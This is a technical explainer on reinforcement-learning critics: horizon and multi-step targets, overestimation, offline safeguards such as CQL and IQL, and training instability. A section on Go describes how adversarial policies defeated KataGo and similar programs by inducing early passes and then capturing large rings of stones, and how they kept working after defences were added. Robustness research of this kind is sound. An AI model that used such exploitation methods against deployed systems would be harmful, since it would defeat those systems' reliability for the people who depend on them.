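Park and colleagues tested whether more data and larger networks would solve the problem in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They used four simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving a 20-button puzzle and a 24-button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task they generated up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, for example by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images.

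None of the four standard methods tested first solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well before the data ran out. Networks with up to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks, but not enough to master them. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the code and the recorded behaviour were sound.

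The clearest evidence that the horizon matters comes from SAC+BC, a method that trains a critic and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Park and colleagues changed only the critic's targets, from one step to 25 steps on the puzzles and 50 on the other tasks. With a billion transitions, success on the 20-button puzzle rose from 16 to 71 percent. In the maze, a fifth of the way through training, success was 82 percent with multi-step targets, compared with 5 percent with one-step targets. Multi-step targets reduce both the accumulation of errors and the time values take to propagate back to earlier states, so this comparison cannot show how much each effect contributed.

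SHARSA, the method they propose, also shortens the horizon of the policy. A high-level policy imitates the data to propose 32 subgoals, each 25 or 50 steps away, and a critic trained on jumps of that length picks the best. A low-level policy then imitates the data to reach it. The success rates with a billion transitions were:

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, one-step targets | 0% | 16% | 16% |
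| SAC+BC, multi-step targets | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Two-level imitation without a critic | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |

SHARSA and a variant that also uses a critic for the low-level actions were the only methods with nontrivial success on all four tasks. The critic helped greatly on the puzzles, where two-level imitation without one almost always failed. On the cubes, two-level imitation without a critic did slightly better than SHARSA, so the progress there came from splitting the policy into two levels.

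SHARSA's 21 percent average on the cubes came almost entirely from one of the five test arrangements, which it reached 99 percent of the time while almost never reaching the others. Its average was higher, at 36 percent, with a tenth of the data. No method reached the fifth goal of the 24-button puzzle. Park and colleagues say that SHARSA's two levels reduce the accumulation of errors but don't eliminate it, and that the method assumes the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

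### What longer targets cost

A multi-step target includes the recorded actions, which the current policy might never take. Suppose a software agent's logs include a run in which it chose a patch at step 120 and deleted an essential configuration file three steps later. The patch is worth 0.7 if the agent continues sensibly, but the state after the deletion is worth only 0.2. An eight-step target for the patch bootstraps from a state after the deletion, so it trains the critic to value the patch at about 0.2. A one-step target bootstraps before the deletion, so it excludes the later mistake.

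Xu and colleagues show that, apart from errors in the final estimate, the bias of an n-step target equals the sum of the advantages of the logged actions after the first. When the policy being evaluated is nearly optimal, almost none of these advantages is positive, so the bias does not average out. Combining it with the square-root rule gives an approximate law for the starting error:

error² ≈ (H / n) × TD loss + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × Ā²

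Here Ā is the average advantage of the logged actions that the targets include. The first term falls as n grows, because there are fewer bootstraps, and the second term rises. For a task of 1,000 steps with a loss of 0.01 at every n, the law gives these errors:

| Steps per target (n) | Logged actions cost 0.001 on average | Logged actions cost 0.01 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
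| 10 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

The longest targets work best when the data is good, and the one-step target works best when the data is ten times worse. The law is a simplification because its derivation ignores interactions between the two kinds of error, but it explains why no single target length n suits every dataset. The best length can also change from step to step within one dataset.

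Xu and colleagues tested this on the combination lock by replacing some of the correct actions in the data with wrong ones. The error of 64-step learning rose sharply even when they replaced only one action in 500, but the error of one-step learning did not change. The lock is an unusually harsh test, though, since a single wrong action near the end of a 4,096-state chain wastes thousands of steps.

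### Lengthening only some targets

At every step, Xu and colleagues' method, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), determines whether to extend a target by comparing the logged action with N alternatives sampled from a model that imitates the data. The critic scores all of these actions. If the logged action scores at least as high as every alternative, the target continues through that action. Otherwise, the target stops there and bootstraps.

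Suppose the critic assigns 0.6 to both the state after the patch and the next logged action, but later events in the run show that the action's value should have been 0.7. HQL adds the difference of 0.1 to the patch's target if the action's gate is open, raising the target to 0.7, and leaves it at 0.6 if the gate is closed. Likewise, a gate that closed at the deletion of the configuration file would keep that mistake from lowering the patch's value.

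On the lock with corrupted data, HQL had a smaller error than both one-step and 64-step learning at every length. After a million steps of online practice on six groups of simulated robot tasks, its mean success rate was 74 percent, against 49 percent for eight-step targets, the best TD baseline. After offline training alone, HQL's mean was 40 percent. Removing the gate while keeping the same 16-step windows produced the weakest method on average, so extending every target lowered success overall.

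About 77 percent of HQL's targets were ordinary one-step targets, 17 percent covered two steps and 6 percent covered three or more. None covered more than six steps, although sixteen were available. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds because it chooses which targets to extend, rather than because it extends them far.

The lengths alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. With N = 4, a logged action no different from the four alternatives has a one-in-five chance of beating them all. If every gate opened at random at that rate, about 80 percent of targets would cover one step, 16 percent two and 4 percent three or more, which is close to the reported lengths. The paper does not report a control in which the gate opens at random equally often. The corrupted lock gives better evidence of real selection, because there HQL avoids the specific mistakes that ruin 64-step targets.

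HQL depends on the critic's own ranking of actions, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation. The method is least reliable where the critic overrates bad logged actions, because the gate then opens and lets in the bias it is meant to keep out. Underrating a good action only closes the gate and leaves a one-step target.

Another way to shorten the chain is to have the critic score a block of several actions as a single decision. This avoids the bias, because the critic evaluates exactly the actions that follow. But the agent cannot react mid-block, and it has to choose among far more possible action sequences. Blocks of eight actions reached 45 percent on the six groups of tasks, and adding HQL's gate between blocks raised this to 81 percent. On a separate set of eight longer tasks, gated blocks of 25 actions averaged 82 percent, compared with 53 percent for ungated 100-step targets, but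 Xu and colleagues ran each method only once per task.

### Penalising estimates that contradict each other

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the one-step target and adds a check over multiple steps. The check uses the fact that acting optimally from now on does at least as well, on average, as following recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally.

Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1, and the critic values the best action at point A at −500. A recorded run goes from A to point B in 50 steps, and the critic values the action taken at B at −300. Copying the run from A would then give −50 − 300 = −350, so the two estimates cannot both be right. Abraham and colleagues add one penalty that lowers the estimate at B and another that raises the estimate for the recorded action at A. Neither penalty applies when the estimates are consistent, so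 a poor recorded action does not lower the value of a good one before it.

On the giant humanoid maze with 100 million recorded transitions, one-step learning never reached any of the five goals. The success rate was 38.4 percent with four-step targets and only 6.1 percent with 64-step targets. With penalties over 64-step segments, it was 75.7 percent, although on one goal it was only 31 percent and varied greatly between runs.

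The penalties also kept the average estimate in the valid range on every goal. Rewards in this maze are never positive, so no value can be above zero. Yet in 14 of 15 one-step runs without the penalties, the average estimate rose above zero, and it grew to more than 900. Independent residuals accumulate too slowly to explain this growth, which is a case of runaway overestimation and has its own causes.

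The method relies on the critic's estimates at both ends of a segment and on the current policy to supply an action that is close to the best, but it does not use the critic's ranking to decide which recorded actions to trust. If the estimates at both ends are wrong by the same amount, they may not conflict.

Uncertain outcomes are a harder problem because the inequality holds only on average, and the method checks it on single runs. Suppose the software agent has a 0.6 chance of success at step 100. In half of its runs, a difficult test then passes and the chance rises to 0.9, and in the other half the test fails and the chance drops to 0.3. All three values are correct, but the method penalizes the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 as a contradiction, which pushes the earlier estimate up and the later one down. The runs where the test fails do not offset this because the penalties are one-sided.

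Abraham and colleagues prove a bound on such false penalties that does not grow with the length of the segment, but the bound is too loose to be reassuring. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no value can exceed 100, while the bound on the average false violation is about 20,000. Their experiments are more informative. The method matched or beat one-step learning at every level of random noise they added to the robots' actions. But such small disturbances are a milder kind of uncertainty than a test that decides whether a whole project succeeds.

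HQL and the penalty method have each done well in their developers' own tests. Xu and colleagues compared them on equal terms and report 74 percent for HQL and 62 percent for the penalty method. In that comparison, HQL reached only 28 percent on the giant humanoid maze, but it had 4 million recorded transitions, whereas the penalty method's 75.7 percent came from 100 million. The two results therefore do not show that the penalty method is better on that maze.

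### Dividing the task in half

Park and colleagues ended their study by asking whether reinforcement learning could avoid TD learning altogether, and mentioned shortest-path algorithms as one possibility. Park and Levine followed this idea in Transitive RL, a method they published with two colleagues later in 2025 for tasks where the agent has to reach a given state in as few steps as possible. The shortest distance from a start to a goal is at most the distance to any midpoint plus the distance from there to the goal, and with the best midpoint the two are equal. A critic can therefore learn a long distance from two shorter ones, and build up to 1,024 steps in ten rounds of doubling.

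Halving joins 1,024 single steps into one route in ten rounds, but those rounds include 1,023 joins, and each can add an error. If all these errors are independent and of the same size, the total is no smaller than with one-step learning. Halving has an advantage when errors are proportional to distance, because the many short joins then contribute little. With independent errors of 1 percent of each estimated distance, the total error over 1,024 steps is about 1.4 percent for halving and about 18 percent for one-step learning.

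The method needs a goal that is itself a state, and distances that add up. Reaching a position in a maze or an arrangement of cubes meets both conditions. HQL and the inequality penalties work with any reward, so they don't require either one. The software agent's task meets neither condition, because users could judge many different programs to work, and a half-finished program has a chance of success rather than a fixed distance to the goal. Even with "all tests pass" as a midpoint, the agent would still need a separate estimate of how likely users are to accept a program that passes.

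## How choosing the highest estimate exploits its errors, and what limits this

A critic's errors can build up even when the agent follows a fixed policy. They do more damage when the agent uses the critic to choose actions, because the agent then tends to choose actions the critic overrates.

### Why the highest of several estimates is too high

Suppose an agent can take ten actions, each with a true value of 0. The critic's estimate for each action contains random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so every estimate is right on average. But the highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average, because it usually has a large positive error. With a hundred actions, it would be 2.51 on average.

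Bootstrapping passes this error on to other estimates. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, trains its estimate for an action toward the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Suppose every reward is 0, every state offers ten such actions, each estimate has its own independent noise, and γ = 0.99. One step back, the target is 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 too high on average. Two steps back, it is 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) = 3.03 too high. The error reaches about 15 after ten steps and 97 after a hundred, and it levels off at the value B that satisfies

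B = 0.99 × (B + 1.54)

which is about 152, although every true value is 0. With the same γ, the independent errors of a fixed policy levelled off at about 7. Taking the maximum makes the average error positive at every step, so there is much less to cancel.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this overestimation in 1993. They calculated that, with n actions, errors spread evenly between −ε and ε can raise a target by as much as γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. For ten actions, that is about 0.8γε.

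The overestimation is usually smaller in practice. If one action is worth 5 more than the others, its estimate will almost always be the highest, and that estimate is right on average. Training also averages out some of the noise. Only the ranking of the estimates affects the choice of action, so the choice suffers mainly where the critic has much less data on some actions than on others.

Even a little noise can produce a large overestimate for the software agent. Suppose it chooses among ten equally good edits at each of its 200 steps, with γ = 1 and noise of only 0.01 in each estimate. Taking the maximum adds about 0.015 per step, or 3 over the whole task, although no true value can exceed 1. A critic whose output cannot exceed 1 would instead rate many early states as almost certain successes.

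A robot arm has too many possible movements for the agent to compare them all. Many algorithms instead train the actor to produce actions that the critic scores highly. This also favors overestimated actions, but more gradually than choosing the highest estimate directly.

### When no outcome can correct the estimate

An agent that acts in the world tests its overestimates by acting on them. If the software agent's critic assigns a value of 0.95 to upgrading every library at once but the true value is 0.2, failed runs soon lower the estimate.

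An agent that learns from a fixed set of logs cannot try an action to check its estimate. If the logs contain upgrades of single libraries but never of all of them together, the critic has to extrapolate, and the agent will never see an outcome that corrects the estimate of 0.95. The error also spreads, because the critic uses 0.95 to compute targets for any state that leads to one where the agent could upgrade everything. More training on the same logs only makes the estimates for those earlier states more consistent with the wrong one.

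This is a likely reason for the runaway estimates that Abraham and colleagues found in the humanoid maze. Their one-step method learned from a fixed dataset and could bootstrap from high values for untried actions.

### A robot that did worse when the critic chose its actions

An agent can also exploit a critic's errors without any further training. In best-of-N selection, a policy proposes N actions and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, tested this with MolmoAct2, a model with 5.5 billion parameters that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They used four groups of simulated tasks under five visual conditions. The averages over the four groups were:

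| Candidates per decision | Predicted advantage of the chosen action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | – | 75.0% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4.3% |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.2% |

The predicted advantage is the highest estimate minus the average over the candidates. Kim and colleagues regard its rise with more candidates, together with the fall in success, as a sign of over-optimisation against an imperfect critic. However, taking the highest of more estimates raises the predicted advantage under any critic, good or bad. If the estimates were normally distributed, going from 4 candidates to 8 would raise it by 38 percent, and going from 4 to 16 would raise it by 72 percent. The measured rises were similar, at 44 and 76 percent, so the evidence against the critic is the collapse in success.

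The critic already included a common safeguard. It scored each action by averaging the estimates of ten networks and subtracting half their standard deviation, so disagreement between the networks lowered the score. Its training targets also used actions from the policy itself instead of the highest-scoring ones, so the selection problem arose when the robot acted and had not already compounded during training.

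The collapse is too large for isolated bad actions to explain. Suppose every failure comes from a single fatal action, and the critic always chooses a fatal action if there is one among the four candidates. A run then succeeds only if none of its proposals, four times as many as usual, is fatal. The probability of this is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, and differences in difficulty between tasks would raise it. The measured success rate was 4.3 percent. More likely, many slightly worse choices added up and brought the robot into positions that the policy could not handle.

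A software fault could also cause such a collapse, so Kim and colleagues checked that they had loaded the right critic, ranked the scores in the right direction and drawn the candidates independently. On two other robot models, the same selection method changed success rates by between −0.4 and +1.6 percentage points. When they used MolmoAct2's critic only to nudge each movement toward a higher score, success rose from 75 to about 76 percent. They argue that, because the critic was trained on limited data, small corrections stay within the range where it is reliable, while selection favours rare candidates that it overrates. This is plausible, but they did not measure the critic's error on the chosen actions.

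### Critics that learn from images

Training a policy against a critic can expose the same weakness. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes robot policies that generate each movement by gradually refining random noise. Because generating movements takes little compute, the method samples many in each recorded state, scores them with a critic and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

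Patil and colleagues ran a simulated insertion task in which the policy and the critic each received either the exact state of the simulation or camera images processed by a fixed vision model. Training worked whenever the critic had the exact state, even if the policy had only images. It failed when the critic had images, and the runs collapsed when only the policy had the exact state. This comparison indicates that the problem lies in the critic rather than in what the policy observes, although it covers only one task. The researchers suspect that critics learn less accurately from images, which leaves more errors to exploit.

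The critic's estimates swung between too high and too low when compared with the returns from 32 runs at the beginning, middle and end of training. Overestimation is therefore only part of the problem, because a large underestimate can also make the policy abandon a good action.

### How the strength of optimisation affects the damage

The same critic error matters more when the policy follows the critic more closely. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, analyse policies that start from a pretrained policy and multiply the probability of each action by

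e^(βQ)

before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. At β = 0, the critic has no effect, and as β grows, the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest estimates.

Their lemma concerns a critic whose error never exceeds ε. It compares the resulting policy with the one that an exact critic would produce, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. The lemma limits this distance to

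½(e^(2βε) − 1)

Dong, Lee and colleagues call this an exponential amplification of critic errors, but the formula is only an upper bound. The distance can never exceed 1, and the bound passes 1 once βε reaches about 0.55. The distance is largest when the critic overrates some actions by ε and underrates all the others by ε, and even then it is at most (e^(βε) − 1)/(e^(βε) + 1).

| βε | Bound in the lemma | True worst case |
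|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 0.76 |

The total policy error therefore does not grow exponentially, but the odds of one overrated action can. Suppose the pretrained software agent upgrades all libraries at once in 0.1 percent of cases. The critic again gives the upgrade 0.95 instead of the correct 0.2, and it correctly gives every alternative 0.7. As a higher β makes the policy more aggressive, the probability of the upgrade rises to 1.2 percent at β = 10, 13 percent at β = 20 and 96 percent at β = 40.

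Lowering β protects the agent but also makes less use of a good critic. Dong, Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed setting works well for both good and bad critics. In a simulated can-moving task, an earlier method with a fixed setting fell from over 80 percent success to near zero, while its training loss rose above 10²⁰. A loss that large means training had become numerically unstable, which the lemma does not cover.

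### Trained opponents against Go programs

An opponent can also search for a program's errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network has a policy head, which proposes moves, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to examine possible continuations, and KataGo plays better when the search takes more steps, called visits, before each move.

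The attacking program, or adversary, learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. Its win rates were:

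| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The adversaries trained against it lose to amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting particular weaknesses rather than by playing good Go. Training them took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

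These results cannot all be attributed to the value network. Without search, KataGo plays directly from its policy head, so the value head affects those games only through its earlier role in training. In the passing trick, the decision to pass came from the policy head. With search, the value head influences every move, and an accurate one should help KataGo avoid the trap. But the search may also fail because the policy head gives the saving move such a low probability that the search hardly examines it. Informal checks of several Go programs found that both the policy and value outputs were badly wrong in positions with such rings. The value network is therefore probably part of the problem, but the win rates do not show how much it contributes.

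The attack on KataGo also works on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other strong programs, according to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The team suspected that the cause was convolutional networks, which all these programs use, so it trained a program that uses a vision transformer instead. The original attack beat that program too.

KataGo's training later included games against the attack. According to the team's website, a KataGo version from May 2023 won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against the original adversary, even without search. But the team then trained its adversary further, and it won 65 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536 visits.

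In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a vision transformer. None withstood adversaries trained specifically against it. The repeatedly trained program, for example, lost to an adversary that used a ring with weak links and then threatened to split it. However, *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR AI, reports that finding new attacks on the defended programs took more computation than attacking the undefended KataGo. The researchers also found it quick and easy to defend against any one fixed attack.

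Fixing every known error in a critic does not show that the next search will find no others. It is better to test the critic against a search that can adapt to it, and to report how much computation that search needed to find an error.

### Using two critics

Overestimation arises because the same noisy estimate both selects an action and supplies its value. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) separates the two uses. One critic, Q₁, selects the action and another, Q₂, supplies its value:

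target = r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁

In the example of ten worthless actions, Q₁ still selects an action that it overrates by 1.54 on average. But if Q₂'s errors are independent of Q₁'s, Q₂'s estimate for that action averages 0, which is correct.

The estimate can be too low when the actions differ in value. If one action is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0, Q₁ selects the best one only about 34 percent of the time, so the average target before discounting is 0.34 instead of 1. This underestimates the value of the best action but is the correct expected value of the action Q₁ selects.

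TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions from 2018, is more cautious. It also trains two critics, and it uses the lower of their estimates for the next action a′:

target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

With independent errors, the lower estimate averages −0.05 when Q₁ selects among the ten worthless actions and −0.56 when neither critic influences the choice. At γ = 0.99, bootstrapping can compound a bias of −0.56 to about −56, so taking the lower estimate can lead to severe underestimation instead of overestimation.

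Both methods depend on the critics making different mistakes, and training often gives them the same ones. The critics usually learn from the same data with the same network design, and in TD3 they also share a target. The table gives the average error in the ten-action example, depending on how much of the variance in the critics' errors is common to both:

| Method | Nothing shared | Half shared | Everything shared |
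|---|---|---|---|
| One critic selects and values | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| One selects, the other values | 0 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| One selects, the lower estimate counts | −0.05 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| Highest average over ten critics | 0.49 | 1.14 | 1.54 |

When the critics share half the variance, even an unlimited number of them would only reduce the last method's error to 1.09, because adding critics averages out the errors that differ between them but not the error they share.

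The extra computation is modest for two critics, but it grows with the number of critics, especially when each one has to process images.

### Lowering the value of untried actions

An agent that learns from logs can treat untried actions as suspect. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the critic's ordinary training loss. A common version for a state s and its recorded action is

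α [log Σ e^(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The sum covers all available actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Reducing the penalty lowers every estimate in proportion to its share of the sum and raises the estimate for the recorded action.

Suppose the logs contain a patch, and the critic's estimates are 0.95 for upgrading all libraries, 0.7 for the patch and 0.4 for a rewrite. Training pushes these estimates down with weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. It also pushes the patch's estimate up with a weight of 1, so that estimate rises overall while the other two fall. The upgrade's estimate falls fastest, and no recorded outcome pushes it back up.

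With this penalty, the estimates no longer simply predict outcomes. A value of 0.3 may mean that an action succeeds 30 percent of the time, or that the penalty lowered its estimate because the action was missing from the logs. A strong penalty can also make the algorithm rank an excellent untried action below a mediocre recorded one. With continuous actions, the algorithm has to approximate the sum by sampling, which takes extra computation.

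Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, penalise only the action that the current policy would take:

c × [Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, recorded action)]

They reason that the critic's errors do harm at exactly this action because the policy update uses the critic there. The penalty needs no extra samples. On two simulated tasks, with three and four cubes, it worked better than training the critic only on recorded actions or penalising the distance from them. Both alternatives performed about as well as using no safeguard.

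Across 50 tasks, the whole method averaged 75 percent success, compared with 68 percent for the trust-region method of Dong, Lee and colleagues. Its success rate was higher on tasks with four cubes (54 percent versus 19) but lower on tasks with two cubes (58 percent versus 81). The two methods also use the critic differently to update the policy, so the penalty may not explain all of the gain or the loss.

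### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids the problem by never asking the critic about an unrecorded action during its training. It learns a state value V(s) from the estimates for recorded actions, using the loss

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, positive and negative values of u count equally, and V settles at the average. With τ closer to 1, actions with values above V count more, so V moves toward the value of the best recorded action. The critic then uses r + γV(s′) as its target.

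If the logs contain the patch (worth 0.7) and the rewrite (worth 0.4) equally often, V is 0.55 with τ = 0.5 and 0.67 with τ = 0.9. Upgrading all libraries has no direct effect on V, however high the critic would rate it.

This does not remove overestimation among the recorded actions. If many of them have a true value of 0 and their estimates contain independent noise of size 1, V settles at about 0.86 with τ = 0.9. Raising τ brings V closer to the value of the best action, but it also increases the influence of the largest overestimates. The method also cannot learn the value of a good action that is missing from the data.

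The protection ends if another part of the system uses the critic to evaluate new actions. For example, an agent could train its critic with IQL and then use it to select among a thousand new proposals. The critic would not have been trained on most of them, and selection would again favour the ones it overrates. Dong, Yoon and colleagues give a similar reason for the weak results of recorded-action training in their experiments, where the policy relied on the critic's estimates for new actions that the policy itself produced.

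### Keeping the policy near the data

Another approach doesn't change the critic but limits how far the policy's actions can move from the recorded ones. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the squared distance between the two actions from the policy's objective. This takes little compute, but distance is a poor measure of risk, because two robot movements that differ by a millimetre can have opposite results and two very different movements may both succeed.

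Dong, Lee and colleagues instead limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their method minimises

λ × KL(new policy, pretrained policy) − expected Q

where the KL term covers the whole process by which the policy generates an action. The algorithm raises λ when the divergence exceeds a chosen limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. This kept training stable on the can task, and success across 50 tasks averaged 68 percent, compared with 46 percent for the best earlier method. The designer still has to choose the limit, and the best choice varied with the type of task. A tight limit keeps the agent close to a weak pretrained policy even when the critic is good.

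A policy can also stay close to the policy it started from at every decision and still end up far from it over a whole run. Best-of-4 selection changes the action distribution by a KL divergence of log 4 − ¾, or about 0.64, which adds up to about 12.7 over 20 decisions. MolmoAct2's failure fits this pattern, since every candidate came from the pretrained policy and the behaviour was still disastrous.

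### What disagreement between critics can reveal

Disagreement between critics can show where their estimates are uncertain. Patil and colleagues use it to decide when to update the policy. If all their critics agree on the sign of an action's advantage, their method uses the estimate closest to zero. If the signs differ, it uses zero, so the action produces no update. For example, the method uses 0.1 when the estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but zero when the first is −0.05 instead.

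This rule stabilised training with images, where imitating successful runs had not been enough, and brought the critic's estimates closer to the actual returns. However, it also makes the agent ignore many small but real improvements. With ten independent critics, pure noise gives all ten estimates the same sign only once in 512 cases. But if an action's true advantage is half the noise's standard deviation, all ten estimates are positive only 2.5 percent of the time.

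Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, use disagreement when they construct the critic's training targets. Their method samples several possible next actions and gives each one the score

average of Q₁ and Q₂ − λ × |Q₁ − Q₂|

The method then shortens the list of candidates only if the best score is far enough above that of the first candidate it would drop. The required gap grows with the disagreement between the critics and includes a minimum uncertainty, because two critics can agree closely and both be wrong. A third critic helps choose from the remaining candidates, and its value for the chosen action cannot exceed the average of the other two. The method mixes this value into the usual target, giving it less weight when the critics disagree.

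With ten candidates, a failure probability of 5 percent and a minimum uncertainty of 0.05, the required gap is 0.35 even if the critics agree perfectly, so the method would not separate the patch at 0.7 from the rewrite at 0.4.

Zou and colleagues tested the method with three learning algorithms on four simulated walking and running tasks, and it had the highest average return in all twelve combinations. But each combination had only three runs, and some margins were tiny. In one case the averages were 8,512 and 8,487, with standard deviations of about 174 and 215. Removing any one of the three main components reduced returns by 4 to 5 percent on average. The method has to evaluate every candidate with all three critics.

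The method's guarantees hold only if the minimum uncertainty matches the critics' real errors. Zou and colleagues report that it does in a small artificial problem with known noise, where this is much easier to check than on a robot. They acknowledge that disagreement cannot reveal an error shared by both selecting critics. The third critic offers limited protection because it learns from the same target as the other two, so a mistake in that target can enter all three.

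Critics are especially likely to share an error where data are missing. If every log shows a successful upgrade of a single library, ten critics may all give estimates between 0.93 and 0.96 for upgrading every library at once. Their estimates would be close because the logs have the same gap for all ten. Testing whether disagreement between critics predicts error requires running a sample of the actions with high estimates and comparing those estimates with the results.

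### When pessimism prevents useful exploration

If the agent can safely try an action, a cautious estimate of its value may do more harm than an optimistic one. Suppose two critics both give the patch its true value of 0.7, but their estimates for a rarely tried rewrite are 0.6 and 0.95. An agent that uses the lower estimate always chooses the patch and never tests the rewrite.

If the rewrite's true value is 0.4, the agent would have about three fewer successes over ten trial runs. If it is 0.8, switching to the rewrite would add about one success in every ten runs from then on. The trial is worthwhile if there is a fair chance that the rewrite is better and hundreds of runs remain, but not if a failed run could destroy the users' data.

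One solution is to use the lower estimate for the training targets and a higher one for choosing which actions to try. The agent then tests uncertain actions without first passing their optimistic estimates on to earlier states. This doesn't help an agent that learns only from logs, because it can't try the actions, so caution is easier to justify for such an agent.

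## How value estimates become unstable or out of date during training

Training updates alone can make a critic's value estimates diverge, even when nothing selects the highest estimate and the task has no choices or rewards. More often, the estimates drift because the policy, the network or its internal features change during training.

### A value that grows although every reward is zero

Runaway growth of this kind requires three conditions together, which Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy data. With function approximation, the critic computes the values of many states from shared weights, so updating the value of one state changes the others. Off-policy data consists of transitions that occur in different proportions from those the evaluated policy would produce. A replay buffer, which stores old transitions for reuse, contains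 such data because earlier policies generated it.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a minimal example in 1996. State A always leads to state B, and B always leads to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The critic has a single weight w, and its estimates are V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w. Setting w to 0 would make both estimates exactly right.

Suppose w starts at 1, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. A TD update at A has a prediction error of 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, which raises w to 1.098. But this also raises V(B) to 2.196, so the next error at A is larger than the last. Each update at A multiplies w by

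1 + α(2γ − 1)

which is 1.098 here. After 100 updates w is about 11,500. A smaller step size only slows the growth, which occurs whenever γ is above 0.5.

Each update at B shrinks w only slightly, multiplying it by 1 − 4α(1 − γ), or 0.996, so it takes 24 of them to undo one update at A. An agent that follows the policy spends nearly all its time in B and easily makes that many. If a dataset contains both transitions equally often, however, w grows by about 9 percent with each pair of updates.

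Removing any one ingredient stops the growth. If each state has its own table entry, raising V(A) does not change V(B). If the targets are actual returns, every target is 0 and each update at A multiplies w by 0.9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, learned successfully. The program bootstrapped and used a neural network, but its data came from the policy it was evaluating.

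With neural networks, combining only two of the three can still be unstable, although the survey says any two are safe together. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, split the condition for stability into a part that depends on off-policy data and a part that depends on the network's nonlinearity. The second part can fail even when the data comes from the current policy.

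### How often estimates diverged in Atari games

DQN combines all three ingredients, yet it learned to play Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, with three runs of each variant per game (*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, 2018). Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so every true value had to lie between −100 and 100. They counted a run as "soft-diverging" if an estimate fell outside that range.

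This happened in 61 percent of runs with ordinary Q-learning. The rate was 33 percent when a second network chose the action but the network in training still supplied its value, and about 10 percent with double Q-learning, where a slowly updated copy supplied the value. Other settings also mattered for ordinary Q-learning:

| Change | Soft-diverging runs before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From one-step to ten-step targets | 94% | 21% |
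| From small to larger networks | 53% | 67% |
| From uniform replay to replaying large errors more often | 52% | 77% |

The effect of network size surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to behave more like a table.

No run diverged without bound, but estimates often passed a million early in training and then fell back below 100. In the two-state example, adding one learnable parameter has a similar effect, as the values rise sharply and then return to 0.

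Van Hasselt and colleagues defined unbounded divergence as a numerical overflow, which their training setup made unlikely. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by at most roughly the step size per update. With a step size of 0.0001 and about 1.2 million updates, few weights could have changed by much more than 120. The value estimates' return to plausible levels is therefore better evidence of stability than the absence of overflows.

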